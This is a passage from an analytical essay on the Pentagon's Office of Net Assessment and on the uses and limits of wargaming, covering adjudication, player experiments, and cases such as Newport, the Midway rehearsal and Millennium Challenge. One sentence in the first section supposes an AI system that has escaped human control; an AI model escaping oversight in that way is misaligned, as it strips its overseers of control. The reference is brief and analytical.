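Krepinevich's claim also has two parts. China's military power has verifiably grown, but later military spending does not settle whether its leaders intended in the 1990s to overturn the international order. Desch adds that China did not build the kind of force that Marshall's revolution had led him to expect. In Desch's view, China has mostly used asymmetric methods, as weaker powers have long done against technologically superior ones.

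Marshall did better on the related question of whether sanctions would make India give up its nuclear weapons. After India tested them in May 1998, a prominent advocate of globalisation assured an academic conference that it would have to give them up because American sanctions would make its debts too expensive. According to *Andy Marshall's Century*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute tribute written after his death in 2019, Marshall thought this was just the kind of illusion that gets the world into trouble. India still has the weapons and has built more.

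There is less evidence that the warning about China changed American plans early on. In May 1994, six years after the commission's report, Marshall complained that the Pentagon was paying little attention to major competitors 20 to 30 years away. Its guidance focused on fighting two regional wars against medium-sized opponents without nuclear weapons.

Desch's harshest charge on this subject is that Marshall's preoccupation with China and the revolution in military affairs led him to ignore terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001. This was a miss, although other agencies had far more people working on terrorism. It is partly explained by the directive that governed the office, which is quoted in *Department of Defense Key Officials* (Office of the Secretary of Defense Historical Office, 2026). The director was to compare American military capabilities with those of "other countries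 or groups of countries". A terrorist network is neither, and nor is an AI system that has escaped human control, so an office working to the same directive could easily leave such a system out.

### Desch's charges and the defence

Desch also criticizes Marshall's career as a whole, saying that Marshall hedged, pursued a steady policy agenda under cover of analysis, and paid some of the people who praised him.

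On the charge of hedging, Desch can quote Marshall's biographers, who concede that the method offers much diagnosis but little prescription. Marshall once told Rumsfeld to think of the competition with the Soviet Union as a game of chess, but never told him which moves to make. Desch suspects that the method has lasted because it is so vague. A possible reply appears in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's tribute, which says Marshall thought predictions were a dangerous foundation for national security because experts had so often been wrong, and wanted officials to consider a wider range of possible futures. That position is reasonable, but if Marshall declined to make predictions, his admirers cannot also credit him with ones that came true.

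The complaint that Marshall had an agenda begins with his 1972 report, which assumed, for planning purposes, that the arms competition would never end. Desch traces Marshall's consistent preference for nuclear forces able to destroy the other side's weapons back to the 1950s. Marshall also contributed to "Team B", a panel of hardliners that the government allowed to second-guess the CIA's view of the Soviet threat. The panel found the threat much more alarming than the CIA did. Desch's most awkward example for Marshall is the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that John F. Kennedy used in the 1960 election. Marshall worked for Kennedy's campaign even though he had seen intelligence indicating that the Soviet arsenal was small, and Desch argues that he should have known the gap was a myth.

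The biographers reply, in effect, that Marshall often argued the other way. He identified weaknesses in the Warsaw Pact's conventional forces and challenged worst-case estimates of their strength. Interviews he sponsored with Soviet émigrés revealed ethnic divisions and demographic problems in the Red Army. He also expected the United States to defeat Iraq easily in 1991.

This evidence counts against the idea that Marshall always exaggerated threats. Desch still has a different objection, which I think is stronger. If Marshall knew that the Soviet economy was in trouble and its army was weak, why was he so keen on an expensive and risky arms race? One answer is that a rival under strain is most likely to give way under pressure. But then Soviet strength and Soviet weakness were both reasons to compete, and it is difficult to see what finding would have led Marshall to advise anything else.

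Desch also examines the record of Marshall's protégés. In a 1989 debate in *International Security* about the balance of conventional forces in Europe, Eliot Cohen, a former member of Marshall's staff, criticised analysts who thought NATO could hold its own. Desch thinks their expectations fit the 1991 war against Iraq better than Cohen's did. Iraq was a different opponent from the Soviet Union, so this is suggestive at most.

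Desch's third complaint is about money. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the think tank where Krepinevich and Watts worked, reportedly received almost $3 million a year from Marshall's office, about 40% of its budget, so losing the contract would have been a disaster. During the Cold War, a leading recipient of the office's money was Phillip Karber of the BDM Corporation, a for-profit research company. The biographers say that Marshall went to outside experts because he was dissatisfied with the CIA's estimates. Desch thinks it equally plausible that he was dissatisfied with its political conclusions.

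Krepinevich's 2025 essay emphasises the office's independence. The office sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's leaders so that the bureaucracy could not water them down, and Marshall told his staff that they were there "to inform, not to please". This protects the office from the rest of the Pentagon, but it doesn't stop contractors from wanting to please the office. Payment is a reason to look for corroboration of what the biographers wrote, though it doesn't make them wrong.

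Gao has no such stake, and admires the method for taking a long view and for treating a rival as something other than a perfectly rational actor. He does not repeat Desch's complaint that threats were exaggerated. He thinks the greatest difficulty is poor data, particularly on how the other side judges its own situation. Citing earlier research, he notes that American analysts playing the Soviet side in simulations tended to assume a rational decision-maker, which distorted the results. He also considers the method better suited to nuclear, naval and air forces than to land war, where morale and organisation count for more. Marshall's team needed elaborate models and indices to explain why Germany won in 1940, although military historians could explain it more simply. Gao also warns against myths about the office's independence and influence. Competitors inside the Pentagon might have shut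 it out or absorbed it if James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense who brought Marshall there, had not protected it.

### Why the record is hard to score

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to judging the office's assessments. The New York Times (2025) quoted Cohen as saying that some of the office's products went to only one or two readers. Even someone with a clearance might never have seen them. Only one of about twenty-five assessments is open to inspection, so outsiders cannot tell whether the others were better or worse than that one.

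Another problem is vague wording. The 1988 commission wrote that China "may well" become a military superpower, which one reader could take to mean a 40% chance and another 80%. The sentence would still have been defensible if China had stagnated. If the commissioners had attached probabilities and dates to their judgments, as forecasters do, readers could have compared a large set of them with what happened.

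The known successes were also picked out afterwards. Suppose that each of the twenty-five assessments contained four claims about the future, and that only one claim in five came true. That poor record would still include twenty correct claims, and a biographer needs only three to illustrate success. Krepinevich and Watts may well have chosen typical examples, but readers can't tell without the full list, including the failures.

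The office's effect is even harder to judge. Desch searched the memoirs of the defence secretaries whom Marshall served and found only two mentions of him, a brief one by Harold Brown and a warm one by Rumsfeld. But secretaries may have good reasons to leave out secret advisers, and Marshall's former staff went on to influential jobs, so the office may have had unrecorded influence. A successful warning can also leave no evidence that it was right, because the danger does not appear if a government acts on it in time.

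### Closed, then partly restored

The office was small for how much people argued about it. Krepinevich put its staff at about a dozen and its research budget at roughly $20 million. Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars* quotes a New York Times report that it cost $10 million to $20 million a year. Even the higher figure is about one dollar in every 42,500 of the Pentagon's $850 billion annual budget.

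The Office of Net Assessment's standing had weakened before 2025. James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded Marshall in May 2015, when the Secretary of Defense wanted the office to do more work on near-term threats as well as its long studies. Gao reports complaints that the office under Baker was inefficient and contracted out too much research, and that Baker had been drawn into political fights. On 7 February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth asking what net assessments the office had produced since 2007 and what contracts it had issued in the past ten years. He suspected that the office was wasting money and not doing its job.

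Hegseth ordered the closure on 13 March. Under his memo, as described in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, civilian staff were to move to other jobs in the department, military staff were to return to their services, and the Pentagon would end all of the office's contracts. The deputy secretary had 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. A 2025 commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS judged the closure at least partly political, citing a Pentagon post on X the day after the order that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax".

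In October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. The OSD Historical Office's list, current to August 2026, however, includes Director of Net Assessment among former positions, last held by Baker, and does not mention a restoration. Both accounts can be right, because the list covers mainly senior posts and, according to its introduction, is not comprehensive. Most likely a smaller office exists at a lower level, but Marshall's old job of advising the secretary directly does not. His supporters had fought hard to keep that direct line. They lost it for a time in 1985, when the office reported to an under secretary, Fred Iklé, who later co-chaired the 1988 commission.

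A 1986 law also makes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff responsible for net assessment, as Gao notes, so some of the work should continue whatever happens to the office.

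## Wargames: what playing a crisis can and cannot show

The games Marshall proposed in 1972 would have covered several years of military planning. Most wargames cover a shorter period, often a single crisis, and their organisers want to see what people decide with little time and poor information. Wargamers disagree about how much those decisions reveal about the real world.

### The parts of a game

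A wargame starts with a question, usually one a sponsor wants answered. The designers write a setting (the countries, map and forces) and a scenario (the story leading up to the first decision). They divide the players into groups called cells, usually Red and Blue. The UK Ministry of Defence adds several others, including Green for local security forces and Orange for non-state armed groups. A control team, which many wargamers call the white cell, runs the game.

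Each cell receives a briefing. In an open game all the players see the same map, while in a closed game a cell learns only what the umpires think its spies and sensors would have found. In its Second World War games of submarine attacks, the Royal Navy made the players watch through a screen that restricted their view.

The cells then make their moves, and one turn may represent a few minutes or a year. The rules can strongly shape these moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game called Intelligence Rising, in which two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each team can take only two policy actions per turn, so it has to neglect something, and it must choose before it knows what the other teams have chosen.

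After the last turn, the players explain their decisions and the analysts compare the explanations with their notes. This works only if somebody has recorded the game properly. The British handbook advises keeping a running log of lessons, because players have forgotten most of them by the end. Even experienced teams find it hard to keep good records. The Intelligence Rising team filled in its write-up form for 17 of 43 games.

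### Seizing a chip factory

Suppose Red and Blue are competing over AI, and the Red players announce that their special forces will seize a chip factory in a neutral country. The adjudication determines what happens next. The numbers below are invented.

Under rule-based adjudication, which the handbook calls rigid, the control team looks up the answer in a rulebook. Red attacks with three units and the guards have one. An attacker with that advantage succeeds on a roll of one to four on a six-sided die. A second roll gives the machines an even chance of surviving. Red therefore gets a working factory with probability 4/6 × 1/2 = 1/3. The players can check every step, and another team could repeat the calculation exactly. But the rules cover only what the designers thought of, so if they wrote no rule about the engineers, the engineers stay and work for the invaders by default.

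An umpire using free adjudication relies on experience instead of a rulebook. She might decide that the assault succeeds but the engineers have fled and foreign suppliers will stop sending spare parts, so the factory Red captures makes nothing for two years. This is probably more realistic than the rulebook's result. But another umpire might have kept the factory running, and the players could not tell which umpire was right. Many organisers compromise with semi-rigid adjudication, in which the umpire rolls dice and may then overrule the result.

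Stephen Downes-Martin of the US Naval War College thinks umpires have far more influence than most organisers admit. In *Adjudication* (2013), he argued that they are dominant players rather than impartial controllers, and that the usual umpiring methods become unreliable on new problems with little data. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, add that in the worst case a white cell, the team that runs the game, could steer it towards the result the sponsor needs to justify a programme.

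In a discussion-only game, the players and umpires agree on the result. One player says the factory would be worthless without its suppliers, others agree, and the group concludes that Red would gain nothing. Such a discussion can bring out facts that neither the rulebook's writers nor the umpire knew, but it also favours whoever argues best or holds the highest rank. Slides from Professional Wargaming, a British site, list "Senior Officer Present" as an adjudication method.

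Chris Engle invented the matrix game, which adds some structure to the argument. According to *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, players give reasons why their action should succeed, and their opponents give reasons why it should not. A referee then assigns a probability of success, and a dice roll decides the outcome.

Depending on the umpiring method, Red's order has produced a one-in-three chance of a working factory, an idle factory, or nothing at all. Blue's players might bomb a working factory but only impose sanctions over an idle one, so a finding about how Blue reacts to losing a chip factory partly reflects the umpiring. The handbook suggests rigid methods for clear problems such as combat, and looser ones where human behaviour matters more. A seizure involves both, so a control team could sensibly use a table to resolve the assault and argument to settle what the factory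 is worth afterwards.

### Four purposes, and teaching

How much the umpiring matters depends on what the organisers want to learn. Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguishes four kinds of game that can inform policy, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise.

System exploration games draw out how experts think a problem works. Specialists might play through the seizure of a chip factory while analysts record what the specialists expect to happen to chip supplies. The result is evidence of what the specialists believe, including where they disagree, and it is only as good as their knowledge of chips.

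Games of alternative conditions compare how players behave in different situations. Organisers could run the seizure scenario many times, giving Blue a large stockpile of chips in half the runs and a small one in the rest. If they assign players to the two versions at random and change nothing else, a difference in Blue's behaviour is evidence that the size of the stockpile caused it, at least among players like these. The other three kinds of game cannot support causal claims in this way.

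Analysts use innovation games to look for new options. A player might propose that Blue quietly offer visas to the factory's engineers before any crisis begins. One run is enough to produce the idea, but testing whether it would work requires other methods.

Evaluation games judge players' decisions against a standard, which works when the standard is accepted, such as a legal duty to consult an ally before using force on its territory. There is no agreed right way to respond to a rival's AGI programme, so scores in a game about one would mostly measure how far players agreed with whoever set the standard.

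Teaching is a separate aim, and a game achieves it if the players understand more or decide better afterwards, even if the scenario is crude. The players' enthusiasm is therefore not evidence about the real world. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College advised designers to choose one main objective, either giving commanders experience of making decisions or giving them information for decisions. Goldblum and Reddie complain that people often confuse exploration with analysis, and most traditional defence gaming is exploration.

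The question put to the players also limits what a wargame can show. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, which advises sponsors, explains that broad questions tend to produce topics for further study, while focused ones produce more specific hypotheses. A sponsor who asks how Red might respond to a new technology should expect a hypothesis to test.

### What a game adds to analysis

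The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known argument for games in a 1987 essay, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2020). He argued that analysis cannot let a person "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He accepted that games also motivate people and let an official playing a Russian leader mock his own government's policies without much risk, but he thought ordinary analysis could in principle produce the same insights.

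An opponent can make a move that the planners didn't think of. Blue's planners may have listed every way to defend a factory against soldiers, but the Red player may buy the company that owns it instead. Blue then has to respond, and may discover that no department is responsible for stopping the sale.

Schelling's remark is true, but it doesn't quite establish his claim that discussion could never produce such insights. A colleague who reads Blue's plan could also think of the purchase. A game gives the other player a strong motive to look for weaknesses and makes the planners deal with what she finds, so its advantage over discussion is a matter of degree. Her idea may also be bad. An article in War on the Rocks describes how organisers can follow a game with other work, such as modelling the best of the technologies that an office identified as promising in the game.

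Peter Perla and ED McGrady, analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, argue in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that wargames put players under emotional stress that planning on paper seldom causes. A player must act on what she has just heard, defend the decision to others in the room, and deal with the results. She may notice that she is afraid of looking weak, or that two of her advisers are protecting their own departments, and a written plan would probably mention neither. Perla and McGrady call what the player goes through synthetic experience, and believe it prepares leaders even for crises that look quite different from the game.

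Perla and McGrady cite suggestive evidence from an experiment in which some students read a plain account of George Washington becoming president and others read a suspenseful one. The second group took longer to confirm that he had been the first president, as if the story had briefly made them doubt a fact they knew well. Perla and McGrady admit that this does not prove much. They also describe wargaming's record as uneven, citing a July 2004 game that seems not to have helped the US Federal Emergency Management Agency when Hurricane Katrina struck the following year.

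If games do work this way, they can also make false beliefs vivid. Perla and McGrady describe how Bill Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, and found it more alarming than anything officials had told him. The White House ran a wargame of such an attack in March 1998, and Clinton later asked Congress to add $294 million to the counterterrorism budget. This is good evidence that stories influence presidents, but little evidence of whether the threat justified the money.

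### The objections and the replies

Critics say that a wargame's findings repeat its designer's assumptions. The clearest case is Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack that former governors, a former senator and other senior figures played in June 2001. The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection, compared with 27 if each patient infects three people. Sam Nunn, the former senator, played the president and later told Congress that the game had shown the country was unprepared. Perla and McGrady, who generally defend games, think the designers got the infection rate wrong and distorted the lessons. The designers had known that too low a rate could also mislead people.

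Adjudication can have the same effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that when the chip supply was disrupted in Intelligence Rising, AI progress slowed but did not stop. The three people who ran the game had also helped design it and wrote the paper. They used their own judgment to decide what the players' policy actions led to, and they acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions. The pattern may therefore reflect their beliefs about chips, though it may also be true of the real supply chain.

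Omissions are harder to spot. Perla and McGrady use "the sanitary fantasy" for games in which nobody on one's own side misbehaves. Their example is American soldiers' abuse of Iraqi detainees at Abu Ghraib prison. Few designers of a game about the Iraq war would have included it, although it changed how the Arab world saw the United States.

The results of games do sometimes contradict the views of the people who commission them. In an example from the British handbook, the American armoured vehicle maker FMC paid for a game to examine a merger with the land systems division of General Dynamics. The players could not reach a deal and found a better partner. FMC's head made them replay the game several times with different assumptions, but the result stayed the same. When he asked why nobody had told him the merger was a dumb idea, an employee said it was because the idea was his.

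A participant in crisis games of the early 1960s told the broadcaster WGBH that he had expected players to escalate easily to the brink of nuclear war, so his first game concentrated on the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command. He said that after many games, nothing much had ever happened there.

In both cases the players overturned an assumption about what people would decide. The Dark Winter players could not overturn the infection rate, because the rules set it. Games can therefore help correct wrong assumptions about how players will behave, but they do very little to correct wrong assumptions about viruses, weapons or chips.

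Another objection is that the players are not the real decision-makers. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) reports that players tend to caricature real countries. Using invented countries does not fully solve this. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation, players treated the large country at the top of the map as Russia, although nothing on the board identified it as Russia. The team behind Intelligence Rising noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

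Organisers can answer the objection that players are not the real decision-makers by recruiting people who have held similar jobs, as Dark Winter's organisers did. They can also point out that an analyst who writes a paper about a foreign leader is not that leader either. The British handbook cites some evidence that role play predicts decisions in conflicts better than a single expert or game theory does. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that players have grudges, favourites and poor memories, much as real officials do. These replies are reasonable for the general behaviour of cabinets and staffs, but weak where the outcome depends on one person, such as the Chinese president.

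Critics also point out that nothing real is at stake in a game. Reddie and colleagues accept that consequences in a game matter only as much as the players care about them, which is why designers work so hard on maps, stories and ways of winning. But low stakes also let players try out policies they would not yet propose seriously, as Schelling noted, and they let FMC's employees tell their boss something they had kept quiet about for two years. Low stakes therefore help when organisers are looking for options, but make it harder to measure how willing people are to take a risk. Someone who readily orders the seizure of a chip factory in a game might hesitate if soldiers could die, while someone else might be bolder in a real emergency than in a game.

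Finally, one run shows only one path. Goldblum and Reddie describe it as "a" potential future, which may not be the most likely one. Running the game many times would show more paths, but to compare runs fairly, designers need to hold events steady, and the easiest way is to script them. Reddie and colleagues describe a conflict among analytical usefulness, realism and engaging play. Scripted events help the analyst but remove the live opponent, who was the main source of surprise in Schelling's argument.

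### Experiments on players

The International Crisis War Game is designed as a controlled experiment. Players with nuclear or cyber expertise act as a national security cabinet for three hours, and researchers vary the scenario to test whether cyberattacks on nuclear command systems make nuclear war more likely. The countries are fictional, the adversary follows a script, and decisions in the first round do not affect the second. In *Wargaming as a Methodology*, Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021) use this game to argue for experimental wargaming, and complain that guild-like communities of wargamers have often resisted social science.

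Goldblum and Reddie used SIGNAL in a similar way, varying the capability cards players held at the start to isolate the effect of low-yield nuclear weapons. They found some support for the view that such weapons make nuclear use more likely and that players use them in place of larger ones.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams to advise an American president on using an AI-controlled weapon during a crisis near Taiwan. They told each team whether the weapon was accurate and whether its crew was well trained. In the second move, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, whatever the team had recommended. The teams then faced a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were. China's attitude affected their choices, but the researchers found no effect from the weapon's accuracy or the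 crew's training.

It would be worrying if advisers chose the same response whether or not a new weapon was accurate, but with 48 teams, the study gives evidence only against a very large effect. If half the teams had the accurate weapon, each group had about 24. By a rough calculation, a comparison of that size would fail more than half the time to detect a real change from 50% to 75% of teams choosing some action.

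Whether players' expertise and background change the results is even less certain. Researchers have used different kinds of players, from the specialists of the International Crisis War Game to the more than 250 students, officials, officers and company employees in a cyber game by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano. Comparing results across these games would not settle the question, because the games also differ. Giving the same game to experts and novices would be a better test, but researchers cannot assign careers at random, so a difference between officers and students might come from age or from whatever led the officers to join the military. Goldblum and Reddie wrote in 2023 that scholars were only beginning to investigate such effects.

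Tucker's *Dereliction of Operational Expertise* recounts that in 1995 the Marine general Paul Van Riper set a group of bankers against Marine generals in a stock exchange simulation and a wargame. The bankers won both. They may have been better at making fast decisions, or the wargame may have rewarded habits learned on a trading floor. A single contest is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

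Players are also poor judges of their own knowledge. Downes-Martin (2019), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, advises organisers to spread experts across the cells and to qualify each finding by the expertise of the cell that produced it. He warns that a game is too short for players to teach one another a subject. If nobody in the Red cell knows how chip factories work, its opinion that a captured factory would keep running is very weak evidence.

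### What to infer from a game

Researchers at the Hoover Institution hold that games do not predict what will happen, but can show how and why an outcome came about. In terms of the chip factory, a game can support the following claims:

- Red could buy the factory instead of attacking it, and Blue's planners had not thought of this. One run is enough.
- These players held back because they feared losing an ally. This requires good notes, and players who explain themselves honestly.
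- A larger stockpile makes players less likely to retaliate. This requires many runs of both versions, with players assigned at random.

It cannot support these:

- There is a 30% chance that Red will seize the factory.
- The captured factory would produce a certain number of chips. Somebody put that number into the game, or an umpire made it up.
- China's president would give the order.
- Blue's policy is sound because the team that chose it won.

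## How wargames have dealt with new weapons

To decide what a weapon does in a game, an umpire needs to know how well it works, and nobody knows that yet about a new weapon. The designers have to guess, and the players cannot correct the guess from inside the game, just as the Dark Winter players could not correct the infection rate. Advocates of wargaming usually cite the US Navy before the Second World War as proof that organisers can handle this problem.

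### Newport between the wars

In 1919 the battleship dominated the US Navy, and aircraft were at best useful helpers. By 1943 aircraft carriers were the core of the fleet. In between, officers studying at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played more than 300 wargames, many of them about a war with Japan. Friedman (2017) examined all the surviving games from the senior course in *Winning a Future War*, a book that the Navy's history office sponsored. He concluded that the games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the shift to carriers.

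Aircraft were feeble in the 1920s but improving fast. A game meant to prepare officers for a war some years away would have misled them if it had used the aircraft of the day, so the rule writers greatly reduced the known limitations of aircraft to see what might be possible in a few years. They wrote rules for bombing, torpedo attacks, air combat, anti-aircraft fire, navigation and reliability. Many officers thought the results were artificial or rigged in favour of impractical technology, and they had a point, since the rules were guesses. Friedman thinks those officers probably judged familiar ships and guns better than any game could, but were much less prepared to judge aircraft.

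The Navy could check the guesses at sea in large exercises called Fleet Problems, which a history by CNA, a naval research centre, dates to 1923–1940. The exercises supplied results for the games' detailed rules and took ideas from the games. One student, Roscoe MacFall, devised a circular formation for the fleet because of a problem he met in gaming. Another student, Chester Nimitz, saw the formation in action and persuaded the fleet to adopt it.

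Players also found that carriers would lose aircraft at a high rate, so the Navy set up programmes before the war to train enough pilots. Japan did not, and could not replace the experienced pilots who died. Under the early rules, a carrier with a damaged flight deck was out of action for the whole campaign. Players often lost their decks, so the Navy looked for decks that could be repaired quickly. Japan's carrier *Shōkaku*, damaged in the Coral Sea in May 1942, missed the Battle of Midway a month later. Joseph Reeves, a graduate of the college, worked out how to operate more aircraft from each ship. At Midway three American carriers operated as many aircraft as four Japanese ones, or a third more per ship.

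The games also affected strategy. After a 1933 game, planners came to accept that a fleet would fail if it crossed the Pacific without seizing bases on the way, and the Marines turned to capturing and defending islands. Players on the Japanese side also made risky night torpedo attacks. According to Friedman, anyone in Japan's position would have been driven to such attacks, though Americans later attributed them to Japanese national character.

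Friedman found no large-scale submarine campaign against Japanese trade in any of the Newport games of a war with Japan, yet American submarines went on to sink more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost. Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, therefore gave the games too much credit after the war. He said officers at Newport had played the war in so many ways that nothing in it surprised him except the kamikazes, the suicide pilots of its last year. The designers knew about submarines, but they had assumed that powerful neutrals, above all the British Empire, would still be trading in the Far East, which would have made such a campaign hard to imagine. The games missed the submarine campaign because of their political setting, whereas anticipating the kamikazes would have required somebody to invent the tactic.

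It is uncertain how much of the new fleet came from the games. The college lost most of its influence after 1934, when the Navy moved it out of the office of the Chief of Naval Operations and into the school system. The building programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships until the approach of war and pressure from President Roosevelt changed that. The influence on officers is easier to see, since all but one of the Navy's admirals had graduated from the college by the time the United States entered the war.

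The Japanese navy also made wargames part of the regular curriculum at its staff college, and its leaders credited them with helping to win the war against Russia in 1904–05, according to CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*. Wargaming alone therefore cannot explain why the American navy adapted better. According to the same article, Japanese games became deterministic between the wars, and officers used the results as evidence.

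### The rehearsal for Midway

From 1 to 4 May 1942, Admiral Yamamoto's commanders rehearsed the attack on Midway aboard the battleship *Yamato*, with his chief of staff, Ugaki Matome, as chief umpire. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, the officer playing the Americans did what Nimitz later did, but an umpire ruled it impossible, and the Japanese got back the ships they had lost in the game.

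The curator Rob Doane looked into the story for the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) and found it was more complicated. The American player attacked with bombers based on Midway. An umpire rolled two dice and scored nine hits, which sank the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* still sank but reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. A month later, American aircraft destroyed both ships on the first day of the real battle.

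All of this comes from one witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded *Akagi*'s air group and attended the game. He described it in a book he co-wrote in 1951 for Japanese readers disillusioned with their wartime leaders. No records of the game survived the war, and no other account confirms his. Historians have found serious errors elsewhere in his work. He wrote that Japanese aircraft at Midway were minutes from taking off when the American dive bombers arrived, but official records place them in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender.

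Even if Fuchida told the truth about the dice, Ugaki had a good reason to overrule them. High-altitude bombers of the time could rarely hit a moving warship. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers and missed with all of them, and dive bombers did the damage. If the umpire simply read the number of hits off the two dice, the rule would have given the bombers at least two hits every time, and nine or more 10 times in 36. Ugaki's three hits were still generous to the bombers, since the B-17s scored none.

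The popular story is therefore a poor example of an umpire suppressing a correct forecast. There is a better case against the rehearsal as a whole, though most of the evidence for it also comes from Fuchida. He recalled that few participants had time to study the plan, and that every operation, up to an assault on Hawaii, went off without the slightest difficulty, largely because Ugaki kept setting aside rulings. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, two historians of the battle, call the event "four days of scripted silliness". Ugaki was judging a plan that his own headquarters was promoting, and he would have found it awkward to tell Yamamoto that it had failed.

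### Proud Prophet

By 1983 the physical effects of nuclear weapons were well known from tests, but nobody knew how a government would respond to their limited use. That June, the Pentagon ran a large secret game, Proud Prophet, in which this question came up. The Pentagon has released only a heavily censored version of the official report, so public knowledge of the game comes mainly from Paul Bracken's book *The Second Nuclear Age*.

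In Bracken's account, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part in secret, and the players worked with real American war plans. One idea they tried was limited nuclear strikes, meant to show resolve and persuade Soviet leaders to stop fighting, but the Red players retaliated. The war grew into a full nuclear exchange that initially killed about half a billion people, and many more would have died from radiation and hunger.

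Bracken credits the game with ending serious interest in several ideas about fighting a limited nuclear war, and with softening the administration's public language. This is plausible, since the official who would have had to approve such plans had watched them fail. But there were also mass protests in Europe in 1983, and that November a NATO exercise alarmed Soviet leaders. Outsiders can't separate the effect of a secret game from that of these events.

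Proud Prophet was a single game in which Americans played the Soviet side, so it cannot establish how likely escalation would have been. The participant interviewed by WGBH recalled that players in the early 1960s had been notably reluctant to go near the nuclear brink. Still, Proud Prophet gave planners a reason to doubt that an opponent would take a limited strike as an invitation to stop. One plausible refusal was enough to raise that doubt, because the plan depended on an enemy cooperating while under attack.

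### Millennium Challenge

In the summer of 2002, the US military staged a $250 million game with 13,500 participants, set in 2007. Computers simulated most of the war, and real troops carried out parts of it at nine sites. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran the game to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept that relied on superior information and precise weapons to win quickly. The adversary was a rogue commander in a Gulf state. Officially he had no nationality, but the U.S. Naval Institute (2002) reported that the setting was Iran and that the regime behaved more like Iraq's.

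Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who had already clashed with the command over an earlier game, led the 90-person Red side. His account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), stayed secret until 2024. Blue had issued an ultimatum with a deadline of 27 July and had rejected two attempts to open talks. As more Blue ships entered the Gulf, Van Riper decided to strike first. Blue could intercept his radio traffic, so he sent the most sensitive messages by courier, and his control towers signalled to aircraft with flashing lights.

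The attack combined missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft with swarms of speedboats packed with explosives. Zenko (2015) reports in *Millennium Challenge* that the attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the carrier, within about ten minutes. Blue had had some warning. Its intelligence summary of 15 July described Red air training as consistent with a nearly simultaneous strike on a major American target. The day before the attack, Van Riper flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft and saw no reaction from Blue.

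The control team then put the ships back. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, told Zenko he had little choice, because real troops were waiting in North Carolina and California to carry out a landing. At a Pentagon press conference that September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002), he said the transport aircraft had been available for only 36 hours.

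He also argued that the sinking resulted partly from how the simulation was run. Real ships taking part had to stay in approved training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match them. The Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon. The ships' simulated defences had also been attacking civilian aircraft and shipping, so the staff switched some of the defences off.

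Van Riper's report bears on the second of these explanations. It describes a software limitation that left Blue unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare therefore recalculated the losses without any hits from those missiles, and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer, the cruiser *Antietam*. The control team nevertheless ruled that Red had destroyed just four ships, none of them a major warship. It chose that number to leave Blue enough ships to continue the exercise.

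The explanation about the ships' position is harder to dismiss, since the fleet would still have been close to shore if some of the missiles were removed. The staff could have rerun the attack in the computer with the ships further away, but with real troops waiting, nobody did. Kernan told reporters that the advantage of simulation was that you can "re-cock" it and repeat it until you have the data you need.

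The more damaging decisions began on 29 July, when the exercise director started giving orders to Red's forces without going through Van Riper. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them. When Blue could not gather enough troops to take four islands, the control team had Red's forces surrender on two of them. Blue also could not find the Red commander, so the staff scripted his location every day until his scheduled death on 9 August.

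Van Riper also asked to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused, saying it did not fit the commander's "persona". Three days later the request was refused again, this time on the grounds that Blue's response would require a higher security classification than the exercise had. In September Kernan gave a third reason, that the real troops had no time to wait for contaminated ground to clear. All three reasons may be true, but the third would have been enough by itself.

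Kernan insisted that nobody had decided the outcome in advance. Yet the command's own final report, which took years to reach the public, acknowledges that the organisers constrained Red's freedom until "the end state was scripted". Van Riper distrusted the new concepts and, Zenko writes, set out to win outright to expose their weaknesses. That made him a good opponent, but perhaps not the best judge of the whole event. In his report, however, he rated many of the constraints as having only a minor effect on the assessment, which makes his harsher judgments more believable.

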